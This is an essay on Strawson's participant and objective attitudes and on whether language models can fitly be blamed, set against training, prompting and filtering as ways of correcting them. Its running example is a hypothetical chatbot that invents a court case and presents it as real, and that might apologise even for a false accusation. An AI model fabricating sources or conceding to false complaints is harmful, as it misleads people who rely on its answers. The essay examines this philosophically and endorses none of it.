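# Participant and objective attitudes toward correcting AI systems

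## Strawson's two attitudes and the ways a language model is corrected

The participant attitude and the objective attitude are two ways of dealing with someone who has behaved badly. We can regard the wrongdoer as a party to a relationship, whom we can blame, thank, forgive and reason with (the participant attitude), or as a thing to understand, manage, treat or train (the objective attitude). The distinction comes from a 1962 lecture on free will by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, which the British Academy published as *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). It has shaped philosophical work on moral responsibility ever since, and philosophers have recently applied it to artificial intelligence, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

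Language models make mistakes, and people correct them in different ways. Users complain to a chatbot in words they might use to a colleague. Companies pay raters to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the answers the raters preferred. Some companies describe in ordinary prose how they want a model to behave and why. Engineers also build filters around a model without changing the model itself. Strawson's distinction helps us ask which of these people, if any, hold the model responsible and which manage it. It also bears on who answers for harm, because if blaming the model makes no sense, either some person or company has to take the blame or nobody does.

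### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

Strawson builds his account on everyday cases. In the best known, someone treads on my hand. The pain may be just as sharp if he does it by accident while trying to help me as if he does it out of contempt or malice, but the contempt or malice provokes a kind and degree of resentment that the accident does not. Similarly, we feel grateful to someone who meant to benefit us, but not to someone whose unrelated plan happened to do us good. Sometimes, as with a calculated insult, the other person's attitude is nearly the whole injury.

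Resentment and gratitude are examples of what Strawson calls reactive attitudes, along with forgiveness, indignation, hurt feelings and guilt. They respond to quality of will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), contrasts them with feelings that don't depend on anyone's will. A fallen tree that blocks the road is frustrating, but resenting it would be a mistake. When the strap of a reliable old bag breaks, the owner is disappointed, but may feel betrayed if it turns out that someone cut it on purpose, with the owner in mind. The distinction matters for software because much of what looks like resentment toward a program could be frustration expressed in the language of resentment.

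Strawson thinks the reactive attitudes rest on a demand that the people we deal with show us some goodwill, or at least no malice or indifference. How much we expect depends on whether they are friends, colleagues or strangers. On his view, making this demand just is being prone to resentment when someone flouts it, rather than consulting a rule before getting angry.

Reactive attitudes come in personal, vicarious and self-directed forms. Hieronymi describes all three with one formula, in which a reactive attitude is x's reaction to the quality of y's will toward z, as x perceives it. When the victim resents the wrongdoer, x and z are the same person. When a bystander feels indignation on the victim's behalf, x, y and z are three different people. When the wrongdoer feels guilt, x and y are the same person. Strawson thinks that human beings who have one of these forms also have the others.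 He calls someone who resents every slight to himself but never feels indignant for anyone else a kind of "moral solipsist", and doubts that such a person is more than a conceptual possibility.

### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

We often withhold resentment from someone who has hurt us, and our reasons are of two kinds, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits these terms to Gary Watson.

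An excuse concerns the act, as in Strawson's examples "He didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative". Someone who accepts an excuse still regards the agent as fully responsible in general, and concludes only that this injury did not show the ill will it seemed to show. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect may not be to blame for it.

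An exemption concerns the agent. Strawson's examples include "he's only a child", "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" (the language is of its time) and "that's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". The harm may have been deliberate, but we stop making the ordinary demand for goodwill on this agent, either for good or for as long as the condition lasts. Strawson also briefly mentions pleas such as "he wasn't himself" and "he was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion", where a normal agent is in abnormal circumstances. In Hieronymi's slogans, which she admits are imperfect, an excuse means that "the will was not ill", while an exemption means that the ill will is there but "does not matter in the usual way".

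Strawson says little in the lecture about what an agent must lack to be exempt, as Russell complains in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*. Russell finds that Strawson conflates abnormality and immaturity with incapacity, and leaves only scattered hints about the relevant capacities: a grip on reality, an ability to follow reasons, a susceptibility to moral feeling, and conduct that makes sense in terms of conscious purposes. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) extrapolates from the human cases to animals, which would be exempt because they cannot take part in the relationships that make up a moral community. A language model fits Strawson's original list badly, because it is neither ill nor immature and there is no normal adult of its kind to compare it with. If models are exempt, it must be because they lack some capacity, and anyone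 who claims they are exempt needs to say which one.

Strawson thinks civilised people tend to shift to the objective attitude toward those we exempt. They see the other person as an object of social policy, someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", guarded against, or simply avoided. This attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger, or the love that two adults feel for each other. Someone who takes it wholly can fight the other person, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

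Later attempts to explain participation have relied heavily on that last remark, as Strawson says little about it beyond the phrase "involvement or participation in a human relationship". Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, discusses a 1974 paper by Lawrence Stern, who holds that reasoning with someone means granting that they can understand the point and might correct you in turn. Beglin thinks this requires too much openness, since we often resent people precisely when we are certain they are wrong. He proposes instead that we take the participant attitude when we relate to others as "normative interlocutors", people with whom we work out what is to matter between us by arguing, objecting and praising.

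His example is a couple about to marry. Fabiana wants to keep her surname, and Matt wants her to take his. If Matt gives in because he has a headache and wants the conversation over, Fabiana keeps her name, but she wanted him to see why her independence matters. Pressing a button that changed his outlook would not help either, because she would have secured the result by mind control, and keeping the name would no longer mean what she wanted it to mean.

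Strawson points out that we can take the objective attitude even toward normal adults, whom we do not exempt from blame. We may do so as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity, though he doubts that we can keep it up for long. For example, a manager who designs an expenses system to prevent dishonest claims takes this attitude toward the staff without believing that they are incapable of honesty. So we cannot infer, just from a developer's treating a model as something to manage, whether the developer thinks the model could ever deserve blame.

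### Optimists, pessimists and what blame is for

In the lecture, Strawson tried to settle a dispute about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature make every event inevitable, including human choices. Those he calls optimists say that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. Optimists can also explain excuses, since blame is generally an effective means of regulation only where the person was not pushed, coerced or ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes a pure version of this view from Moritz Schlick, who wrote in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask about "the correct point of application of the motive". J. J. C. Smart held in 1961 that calling someone responsible for an act means saying that he would have refrained if he had had a motive to.

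Pessimists find this appalling because they think whether a man deserves blame depends on what he did and how freely he did it, not on the good effects of blaming him. They add that real desert requires a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. Their objection has force even without the claim about freedom. R. Jay Wallace, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, notes that blame is directed at the wrongdoer, whereas a concern with good outcomes extends to anyone the blame might influence. Someone who acted strictly on that concern could even have reason to treat a person everyone knows is innocent as blameworthy.

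Strawson agrees with the pessimists that the optimists have left something out but, unlike them, he thinks it is the reactive attitudes themselves. An account of punishment purely in terms of policy, treatment and control describes a world in which people take only the objective attitude to offenders and nobody blames anyone in the familiar sense. As Strawson writes, "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them." He grants that blame regulates behaviour, and that we may have good reason to drop a practice that turns out not to. But he thinks we misunderstand even the way blame works if we forget that it expresses an attitude. For example, a friend's rebuke has an effect largely because the friend means it. Strawson also asks who the optimists' advice could be for if everyone is to be managed, and answers that it is for the powerful, the authorities.

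Strawson's separate argument about determinism also applies to machines. He holds that we adopt the objective attitude toward a person because we see him as unfit for ordinary relationships or because we want the distance, and never because his behaviour had causes. People sometimes say that nobody can blame a language model because its answers are just the output of a computation. If Strawson is right, that is the wrong sort of reason, and the argument has to be about what the model can and cannot do.

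Strawson later conceded a gap in this argument. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, describes a 1995 exchange in which Rajendra Prasad pointed out that determinism might imply none of the usual excuses or exemptions and still be a reason against blame. Strawson agreed, and then listed conditions for responsible action, which he had avoided doing in the lecture. The agent must be free of overwhelming compulsion, have the resources and opportunity to act otherwise, know what he is doing, be aware of other possibilities, and choose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences. De Mesel reads the list as compatible with the lecture, because the conditions specify when the concept of responsibility applies, while our concern with quality of will explains why we have the concept. For an argument about machines, the list is more useful than anything in the lecture because one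 can consider each condition in turn.

Strawson defends the reactive attitudes as a whole, but this does not justify any particular outburst. He calls them especially prone to self-deception and "unconscious sadism". *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on how people assign blame for robots' errors, repeats a sharper criticism from the philosopher Kate Manne, that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power and keep vulnerable groups in line, and do not reliably pick out moral wrongs. People's anger at chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots deserve it.

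Schlick thought that punishment should be concerned only with setting up the causes of future conduct. Strawson argues that this kind of account leaves out attitudes such as resentment and gratitude when applied to how people treat one another, but it is almost literally true of how an engineer trains a language model.

### What training changes and what a message changes

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a large language model, in the strict sense, as a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. The function does nothing on its own. A chatbot is a larger system that runs the function, picks a likely token, adds that token to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. People use "model" for both the function and the whole chatbot,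 as do most of the sources on blame.

The weights are the numbers inside the function that determine which probabilities it produces for a given text. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a program sets the weights by comparing the model's output with a target, shifting each weight a little in the direction that would have brought the output closer, and repeating this over an enormous number of examples. In the first and longest stage, the target is the next token in text that people have written. Developers then do post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refinement for specific tasks after the main training. Post-training includes preference training, in which raters compare answers and their choices are turned into scores used to adjust the weights. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback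 (RLHF).

A prompt is the text a model receives before it produces a reply. In a chatbot, it usually contains standing instructions from the developer, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message. The same weights give different replies to different prompts, much as a person gives different answers to different questions.

A language model can be corrected in training or in conversation. Correction in training changes the weights, and therefore the replies that everyone who uses that version of the model will get in future conversations. Correction in conversation changes only the prompt. A user's objection becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next reply, and its tone matters as well as its content. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes that emotional language shifts the probabilities of possible outputs, because the model has learned statistical associations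 from the way people write to each other. An angry message can therefore work very well. But when the user starts a new conversation, the objection is no longer in the prompt, and the weights have not changed.

In practice, a user's correction can sometimes have effects beyond the conversation. Some chatbots save notes about a user and insert them into later prompts, and some companies collect conversations or thumbs-down clicks for future training. A complaint can change the weights through such training, but only if the company decides to use it, and the user typically doesn't know whether it did.

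Arguing with a chatbot looks like what Fabiana wanted to do with Matt, and adjusting its weights looks like pressing the button. Between people, persuasion is the respectable method and also tends to last. But a chatbot that concedes a point may make the same error for the next user a minute later, and only adjusting its weights has a lasting effect. The parallel is imperfect because Matt had an outlook of his own for the button to override, and it is much less clear whether a model has anything like that before developers train it to behave in a certain way.

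### Four corrections of one invented citation

In a hypothetical example, a tenant who has fallen on a broken stair asks a chatbot for court decisions about landlords and stairs. The reply gives three, each with the names of the parties, a court, a year and a one-sentence summary of the ruling. Two are real, but the third does not exist. This could happen because a language model generates probable text, and a plausible case name is probable text whether or not any court heard the case.

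Four people now respond. The tenant types "you lied to me". A rater compares the same answer with one that listed only the two real cases and marks the second one as better. A developer adds a passage on honesty to the written principles the company uses to train the model. An engineer installs a citation checker, a program that looks up every case in a legal database and holds back any it cannot find.

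The tenant's message sounds like the plainest form of the participant attitude, but it can be read in other ways. Lying requires an intent to mislead, so the accusation, if the tenant means it, is about quality of will. The tenant's attitude would be participant if they took the invented case as a sign of disregard, wanted the model to acknowledge this, and would be mollified by a good excuse. But people also type such things because they have noticed that a blunt accusation tends to get a more careful second answer. A tenant with that motive is managing the model and only pretending to quarrel. Or the message may express frustration, as with the broken strap. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) lists things we say about gadgets without a second thought, such as that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", and "lied" can be a turn of phrase in the same way.

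The tenant might also be angry with the company and have nowhere else to express it. The Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) considers the idea that anger at a machine is really anger at its designers, but doubts that this explains all of it. The tenant might even think their own anger is unfitting and still feel it. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, takes it as uncontroversial that anger at a car for breaking down is unfitting, but adds that judging an emotion unfitting does not by itself make a person stop feeling it.

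The tenant's reaction to the next reply often reveals their attitude better than the accusation does. Suppose the chatbot says it is sorry. On Strawson's account, asking for forgiveness involves admitting that one's attitude could justifiably be resented and repudiating that attitude for the future. *Beyond Bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots are not the kind of agents who can apologise, whatever they say. A tenant who takes the participant attitude has a stake in whether that is true, while one who is managing the model cares only whether the next list of cases is accurate.

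Suppose a friend of the tenant defends the chatbot. The friend might say "It had no database to look things up in", which has the form of an excuse, like "he didn't know". Pointing out that the developer's standing instructions required three cases in every answer also has the form of an excuse, like "they left him no alternative". "It only predicts text" has the form of an exemption. Someone who offers the missing database as an excuse is already treating the model, perhaps without noticing, as something one could in principle blame. But an engineer might use the same sentence about the database to diagnose a fault, with no thought of blame.

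The rater's mark is harder to interpret because it contains so little information. Most raters presumably compare the two answers against guidelines and move on, which is the objective attitude as an aid to policy. A rater who used to work in a law office might instead feel indignant on behalf of the people who will rely on invented cases, and mark the answer down as a rebuke. In Hieronymi's formula, the rater would be x, the model y and the future client z. But a rebuke is a form of what philosophers who follow Watson call moral address, blame understood as a message in which the person blaming makes a demand and expects the target to understand and answer. The mark doesn't convey that demand. It records only a preference for one answer over the other, so an indignant rater and a bored one who prefer the same answer leave the same record and change the weights by the same amount.

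The wording of the developer's passage doesn't settle whether the developer's attitude is participant or objective, since a developer with either attitude could publish the same text. Suppose the passage tells the model never to invent a source, because people act on what they read and may lose a case or a home. This gives a reason, and Strawson thinks nobody can sincerely give reasons from a wholly objective standpoint. The attitude would be participant if the developer wrote the passage for a reader who might take the point, and would reconsider the wording if the model's answers revealed a good objection. It would be objective if the developer had tried the rule with and without reasons, found fewer invented citations with them, and kept them only for that effect, as a tool for changing the weights like the button.

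The citation checker comes closest to a pure case of the objective attitude, since using it places no demand on the model. The engineer treats invented citations as a hazard and will be content if the model keeps inventing cases, as long as none get through. Even so, law firms check the citations of junior lawyers whom they also hold responsible, and nobody thinks the checking insults them. Whether the engineer's attitude is participant depends on something other than the checker, such as a feeling that the model ought to have known better and that the checker is there because the model has lost the firm's trust. The engineer may well feel some of this, and even swear at the model, but install the checker anyway. Strawson says that the two attitudes are profoundly opposed, but he allows that they do not altogether exclude each other, even in a single situation.

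## Arguments over whether a language model can be a fit target of blame

The tenant who types "you lied to me" may sincerely resent the chatbot and still be making a mistake, because a sincere emotion can be unfitting. Resentment is fitting when it responds to ill will in an agent who is not exempt from blame, just as fear is fitting when it responds to danger. Whether people actually blame machines is a separate, empirical question. Philosophers disagree about which missing capacity, if any, exempts a language model from blame.

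Researchers can test for some of the capacities that philosophers have proposed as conditions for blame, such as giving reasons or sticking to a commitment, and engineers might add them to a model. Other proposed capacities involve feeling something or having something to lose, and a model could pass every test of ability without our knowing whether it had them. Several of the best-known arguments also date from before chatbots could discuss their own mistakes, and some of their premises seem more doubtful now than they did then.

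### Ordinary capacities and the exemption of "weak AI"

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, start from the premise that any AI we hold responsible would join an existing moral community. The members of that community have to understand one another's blame, so we should judge machines by the standards we already apply to people rather than write a separate theory for software. Smith and Vickers take Strawson's account as the standard and ask what an agent needs in order not to be exempt from blame.

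On this account, a responsible agent must be able to have reactive attitudes, see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment or regard, and respond to them. An agent that lacks any of these capacities is exempt from blame. For example, a baby who throws food may cry when a parent shouts, but doesn't take the shouting as a demand for more consideration.

This leaves open how much of each capacity an agent needs, and in what form. They turn to Hieronymi, who thinks the actual moral community sets the standard. In her view, our demands on each other developed around the capacities people ordinarily have. If human beings had a very different emotional makeup, we would expect different things of one another and blame would work differently. We exempt people who lack the ordinary capacities because they cannot cope with a system that presupposes those capacities.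 This is why the paper's title includes the phrase "statistically responsible".

On this view, an AI system is responsible if it meets two conditions. Members of the community must be disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes, and it must really have the ordinary core capacities, not just seem to. The first condition is not enough on its own. Someone who bangs a knee on a coffee table might sincerely resent the table, but that cannot make it responsible. A mugger who hits the same knee differs from the table because he has a will that the blow can express.

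The psychopath is a closer comparison for a chatbot, because psychopaths often follow social rules and pass for full members of the community. But they lack empathy, and Smith and Vickers think that once we recognise this we move to the objective attitude, even if we are still angry and punish them.

They define weak AI as a system that mimics human behaviour successfully but has no will or inner life. Strong AI behaves the same way but has an inner life. Weak AI therefore fails the second condition, however convincingly it replies to an angry user. The argument depends mainly on emotion. Reactive attitudes consist partly of emotions, so a machine without emotions cannot have these attitudes and lacks the first core capacity. Weak AI is therefore exempt, and only strong AI with the right emotional capacities could be responsible.

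In a footnote, they consider an objection that exemption is the wrong category. We exempt a child from a demand that we make of adults, but nobody makes that demand of an alarm clock, so there is nothing to exempt it from. They accept this, since weak AI is not responsible either way. The difference matters more for chatbots. People ask a chatbot for things, correct it and receive its apologies, and in such exchanges we normally expect some regard from the other party. Reminding ourselves that the chatbot is only a program therefore feels like withdrawing an expectation, as we do when we exempt someone, even if the chatbot is no more capable of ill will than a table.

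The verdict on weak AI follows from the definition, so it does not settle whether any particular model is weak. In 2021 Smith and Vickers thought strong AI was quite distant. The language models of 2026 hold long conversations, carry out complicated projects and argue about their own errors. They come much closer to meeting the part of the definition about behaviour, but this is little evidence that they meet the part about inner life. Smith and Vickers foresaw the difficulty and borrowed octopus researchers' rule of ascribing a humanlike capacity only when nothing else can explain the behaviour. Unlike an octopus, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human text, including quarrels and apologies, so a remorseful reply can always be explained by its resemblance to what people write when someone reproaches them. Hardly any reply could meet the standard, so the evidence would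 have to come from inside the model or from behaviour that the training text does not explain.

The appeal to what is ordinary raises the question of whether AI systems' capacities would become the ordinary ones if these systems came to take part in most morally important decisions. Smith and Vickers reply that if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, we still wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder. That is surely right, but it suggests that the standard never depended on numbers. It depends on who already counts as a member, and they take human adults as the model. A machine could then be exempt because its capacities are unusual, even if they served just as well for keeping promises and answering complaints, and it isn't obvious why being unusual should matter so much.

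### Coeckelbergh on appearances and relations

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh rejects the second condition. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he points out that we never inspect the mental states of the people we blame. Even a court deciding whether a murderer was responsible relies on how the accused appears and on an imaginative reconstruction of the crime. Some reconstructions are better than others, so such judgments need not be arbitrary. He thinks we can treat robots similarly. If a machine appears to us as an agent, we are justified in ascribing "virtual" agency and responsibility to it to the extent that it resembles us.

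The later work extends this into a general approach to moral standing. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) contrasts the standard approach, which starts from an entity's properties, with his own, which starts from moral relations and what makes it possible to ascribe moral status. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) note that his approach gives language a place alongside social relations. The approach suits chatbots because we relate to them almost entirely through language.

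Smith and Vickers agree with much of this. They think we find out what machines are like by living with them, and that we don't need conclusive proof that they have a will, since we don't have such proof for our neighbours. But they insist that appearances can be wrong. Suppose someone with a severe but invisible developmental disability injures me. I resent him, then learn of the disability and realise that my resentment, though understandable, was misplaced from the start. Coeckelbergh could say that the man now appears different to me. But it is hard to explain why the second appearance should correct the first unless it is better evidence of something that was true all along.

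*On and beyond artifacts in moral relations* offers a more sympathetic criticism. It accepts the move away from properties but objects that the relational view ends in moral relativism and neglects power. Its account of power draws on Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault. The criticism has some force for commercial chatbots, because the developer chooses the name, the voice and the readiness to apologise, and so has a lot of control over whether a product appears to be an agent. If appearing to be an agent were enough to make a product a fit target of blame, a company could design one to take the blame.

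Coeckelbergh's earlier position, however, is that virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment. The tenant would be entitled to act out a reproach, which might be useful, but this is close to what Strawson describes as pretending to quarrel.

### Character, judgement and regard

This section has so far used "responsible" in only one sense. Tollon follows David Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, in distinguishing three, because someone can be exempt in one sense but not in another. Shoemaker thinks it may be inappropriate to resent psychopaths, but that we can still despise their cruelty and expect them to give their reasons. Machines could likewise be exempt from responsibility in some senses but not in others.

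Attributability concerns character. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what they care about or are committed to, and people typically respond with admiration or disdain. If a considerate partner snaps at you during a terrible month at work, the outburst doesn't express what they stand for, and you don't disdain them for it. Answerability concerns judgement. An answerable agent can justify having done one thing instead of another, and may feel pride or regret about the decision. Accountability concerns regard for others, and we hold people responsible in this sense when we resent them. It involves a confrontation in which the injured person explains the complaint and the other person can appreciate it.

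Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt in all three senses, so the objective attitude toward them is justified. On attributability, he says that machines care about nothing and that any values they seem to have come from the people who designed and deployed them. The claim about values is now too simple, because a developer can give a model fairly stable dispositions, making one model reliably cautious and another reckless, without choosing what it does on each occasion. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a discussion of an android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf, distinguishes a programmer from an operator. If someone steers an android by remote control, its agency is the operator's, and to resent the android is to resent the operator. Nobody steers a chatbot this way, so on this distinction, resentment of the chatbot isn't automatically resentment of the developer.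 The developer did not choose to invent the tenant's third case, though releasing a model that invents cases may itself have shown disregard for people like the tenant.

The remaining claim is that machines don't care about anything. A model's dispositions are some evidence of caring if caring means reliably protecting and pursuing things, but not if it requires feeling, because a thermostat also reliably protects something. Tollon does not decide between these accounts of caring, and the case for exempting machines from attributability depends on which is correct.

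The argument about answerability is now the most dated. In 2022 Tollon could say that an AI system offers at best a technical explanation of its behaviour. Such an explanation describes what happened in the system, whereas a justification appeals to standards outside it, as when a doctor defends a treatment as good for the patient. But if we ask a chatbot in 2026 why it listed a non-existent case, it may well say that it should have offered only two cases, because the tenant might rely on the list in court. This answer has the form of a justification, or at least of self-criticism by an outside standard. The remaining objection is that the model composed the answer afterwards, and the reason it gives may have played no part in producing the list. People invent reasons for their conduct too, but we assume that they often act on the reasons they give. Researchers can investigate whether a model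 does so as well, and the answer may differ between models and tasks.

Tollon discusses a more modest standard from Daniel Tigard, "technological answerability", which a system meets if it recognises when people demand an answer and responds accordingly. A streaming service would meet it by telling a viewer, on request, why it recommended a programme. Tollon thinks such answers might satisfy us psychologically without meeting the demands of moral responsibility, and he worries that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in their products. This worry is more pressing now that chatbots easily meet Tigard's standard, since a tenant who gets a graceful apology from a company's chatbot may never complain to the company itself.

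On accountability, Tollon says that existing AI cannot weigh other people's interests, so it can't show poor regard for them, and that it cannot take up the perspective of someone it has harmed. The first claim is about ability, and models can now describe what a tenant stands to lose and change their advice because of it. The second could also be about ability, but Tollon defends it by appealing to the fact that no AI is conscious yet, which concerns what machines experience. If that is the real objection, improvements in how models handle other people's interests will not answer it.

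### Keshet on commitments and reasons

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models built on the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, are not morally responsible. On this account, responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments, so that the agent can answer for them, justify them or repudiate them. A person who deceives someone acts in this way, while a person who hits someone during an epileptic seizure does not. Commitments require "intrinsic intentionality" and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. An agent with both has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility, whether or not determinism is true. Keshet argues that language models have neither, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

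Intentionality is philosophers' word for being about something. If I see a dog and think "there's a dog in the yard", my thought is about the dog and means something to me. Its intentionality is intrinsic because its meaning doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's words are like the thermometer's reading, and that its outputs are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons".

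The paper's title refers to the random step in which the program picks one of the likely tokens. If the tenant had asked the same question twice, one reply might have included the invented case and the other not, but nobody would have chosen between them. Keshet is right that this variation is not choice, but it isn't evidence against choice either. A program can also always take the most probable token, and nobody thinks that removing the randomness would make the model more or less responsible. Keshet's important claim is that nothing elsewhere in the process amounts to choosing. Keshet extends this claim to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models may generate several lines of argument and select one by its likelihood, its consistency with the others or an external score, but on this view they do not recognise any of the arguments as a reason.

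Part of the case rests on a description of training that fits only its first stage. Keshet writes that models learn to predict the next token of existing text, and that sampling comes in only after training. But in reinforcement learning, including RLHF, the model samples answers during training, and those answers are scored. If the score depends on whether a cited case exists, training pushes the model toward answers that track whether it exists. This does not prove that the model treats a case's non-existence as a reason to leave it out, but we cannot argue that it doesn't on the ground that it was taught only the statistics of language.

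Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would also object that "governed by statistical patterns" and "guided by reasons" may describe the same process at different levels, just as "neurons fired" and "she saw the point" may both be true of a person. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about how the states inside a system cause one another, so this reply does not answer their objection. To exclude a model on functionalist grounds, one would have to look inside it and show that it lacks the right organisation.

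Keshet's point about commitment is more persuasive. A model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. A good model in 2026 can often notice and resolve the conflict when both statements occur in the same conversation, but usually not when they occur in separate ones. Longer memory would help, but it is less clear whether a model that remembered and honoured everything it had said would be committed to it. Keshet would say no, because the words would still mean nothing to the model.

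This last step relies on two older arguments. John Searle held in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is never enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols have no grounding in the world. Harnad's argument becomes somewhat weaker as models learn from images and sound and receive the results of their own actions on a computer. Keshet replies that their grounding remains limited, because models that take images still rely heavily on text. That may be true, but it could change. Searle's argument would apply to any program, however capable, and philosophers have disagreed about it for more than forty years.

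### Answering a reproach

Blame can also be unfitting because its target cannot understand the demand it makes. This follows if blame is moral address, as Watson suggested in 1987, and it explains why we exempt toddlers. Michael McKenna developed the idea in a 2012 book that compares responsibility to a conversation. The wrongful act is like an opening remark because it reveals the agent's regard for others. The person who blames responds, and the wrongdoer then gives an account by apologising, offering an excuse or defending the act.

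In his work on the "second-person standpoint", Stephen Darwall emphasises authority. If you are standing on my foot, I might point out that pain is bad and that you can reduce it. Or I might demand that you get off, giving you a reason that depends on my right to demand it. In doing so, I assume that you can recognise my authority and hold yourself to what I ask. An apology that consists only of saying whatever calms me down falls short of this.

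Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, takes from Watson the idea that the participant attitude is a framework that gives people reasons. When Jane falls on the stairs and a stranger, Charlie, walks past without showing concern, the two are already in an interpersonal relationship, though they have never met. That relationship gave Charlie a reason to show concern, and it gives Jane a reason to resent his indifference. Ho argues that robots without personhood are outside this framework even if they behave as well as we do. Ho stipulates that these robots lack emotions, consciousness and a sense of self, and leaves open whether a given language model is a robot of this kind.

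To test a fluent chatbot against these criteria, suppose it answers the tenant by admitting that it presented an invented case as real, saying that this could have damaged the tenant's claim, apologising, and repeating the two real cases. It has distinguished a reproach from a request, identified the standard that its answer broke, and adjusted its next answer to the complaint. A toddler can't do that, and neither can many adults when they are angry. If understanding moral address were simply the ability to reply appropriately, current models would have a good deal of it.

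Suppose the tenant then complains, wrongly, that one of the remaining cases is invented too. If the chatbot apologises just as readily, we should doubt that its first apology was a response to the demand and not just to the tenant's tone. Someone who can take part in moral address can also reject an unjust accusation. We can test this ability by pairing true reproaches with false ones. A model that reliably told them apart would satisfy more of Darwall's condition than one that always apologised.

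Holding oneself to a demand takes time as well as understanding. The chatbot may promise to check its citations from now on, but the promise, like the tenant's complaint, usually lapses when the conversation ends. It is also unclear whether the promise was made by the model's weights, this one conversation, or the whole product with its filters and instructions, each of which lasts for a different length of time. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a short forum post, observes that until recently anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible, so nobody had to check for the two separately. A commenter on the post says that language models cannot make amends or suffer penalties, and do not persist as a coherent thing. Engineers could supply some of what is missing. A system with access to a bank account could refund the tenant, and one with a lasting memory could keep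 its promise. Penalties are harder to supply, because retraining a model or shutting it down penalizes it only if it is worse off as a result.

McKenna's comparison of blame to conversation raises a more basic problem. For him, the conversation begins with the wrongdoer's act, which expresses their regard for the victim. If the invented case expressed no disregard, because the model had no regard or disregard to express, then the tenant's blame has nothing to reply to. Even a perfect apology from the chatbot may not help, since the quality of an apology cannot show that the original act expressed anything.

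### The comparison with corporations

Corporations look like a counterexample to the idea that only creatures with feelings can be fit targets of blame. In a 2003 article that Smith and Vickers discuss at length, Deborah Tollefsen points out that we have reactive attitudes toward companies themselves. People resent the tobacco companies that lied about cigarettes, not only their chief executives. We can also blame a member of Congress for one vote and the caucus for another, which suggests that the group is a separate target.

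Tollefsen proposes that such attitudes toward a group are appropriate if its behaviour shows ill will and it is capable of moral address. She thinks groups can meet the second condition because they have procedures for deliberating. A company, for example, gathers more information than any one of its members has, considers what to do and reaches a decision of its own. Smith and Vickers reply that AI meets neither condition. It may collect and sort information, and perhaps even deliberate in some sense, but they see no sign that it does so out of respect for moral considerations.

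If deliberation is the test, the gap between models and companies is narrower than it was in 2021. A language model can weigh the arguments for and against a decision, and employees now use models to draft the documents in which companies deliberate. But companies, unlike models, consist of people who can understand a complaint and feel ashamed on the group's behalf. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of collective action, argues that members can feel remorse for what their group did even if they took no part in it. Companies also have money, reputations and a lasting legal identity, which models lack. Corporate blame therefore shows that the target need not be a single conscious individual, but leaves open whether a target could contain no consciousness at all. The developer is usually a corporation, so if Tollefsen is right, the tenant already has one fit target. The dispute about responsibility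 gaps is over whether there is always such a target when AI causes harm.

### Consciousness, emotion and having something at stake

In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Søvik (2022) divides the field into "standardists", who require inner states such as rationality, free will or consciousness, and "functionalists", who look to behaviour and reactions. Semler (2025) gives the most careful defence of responsibility without consciousness in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler's position falls between the two camps, requiring beliefs, desires and understanding but arguing that an agent could have all of them without experiencing anything.

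Semler's argument is about phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as the way a pain hurts. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness, meaning states whose content is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that works exactly like a human but feels nothing. A zombie that touched a hot stove would scream and pull its hand away but feel no pain.

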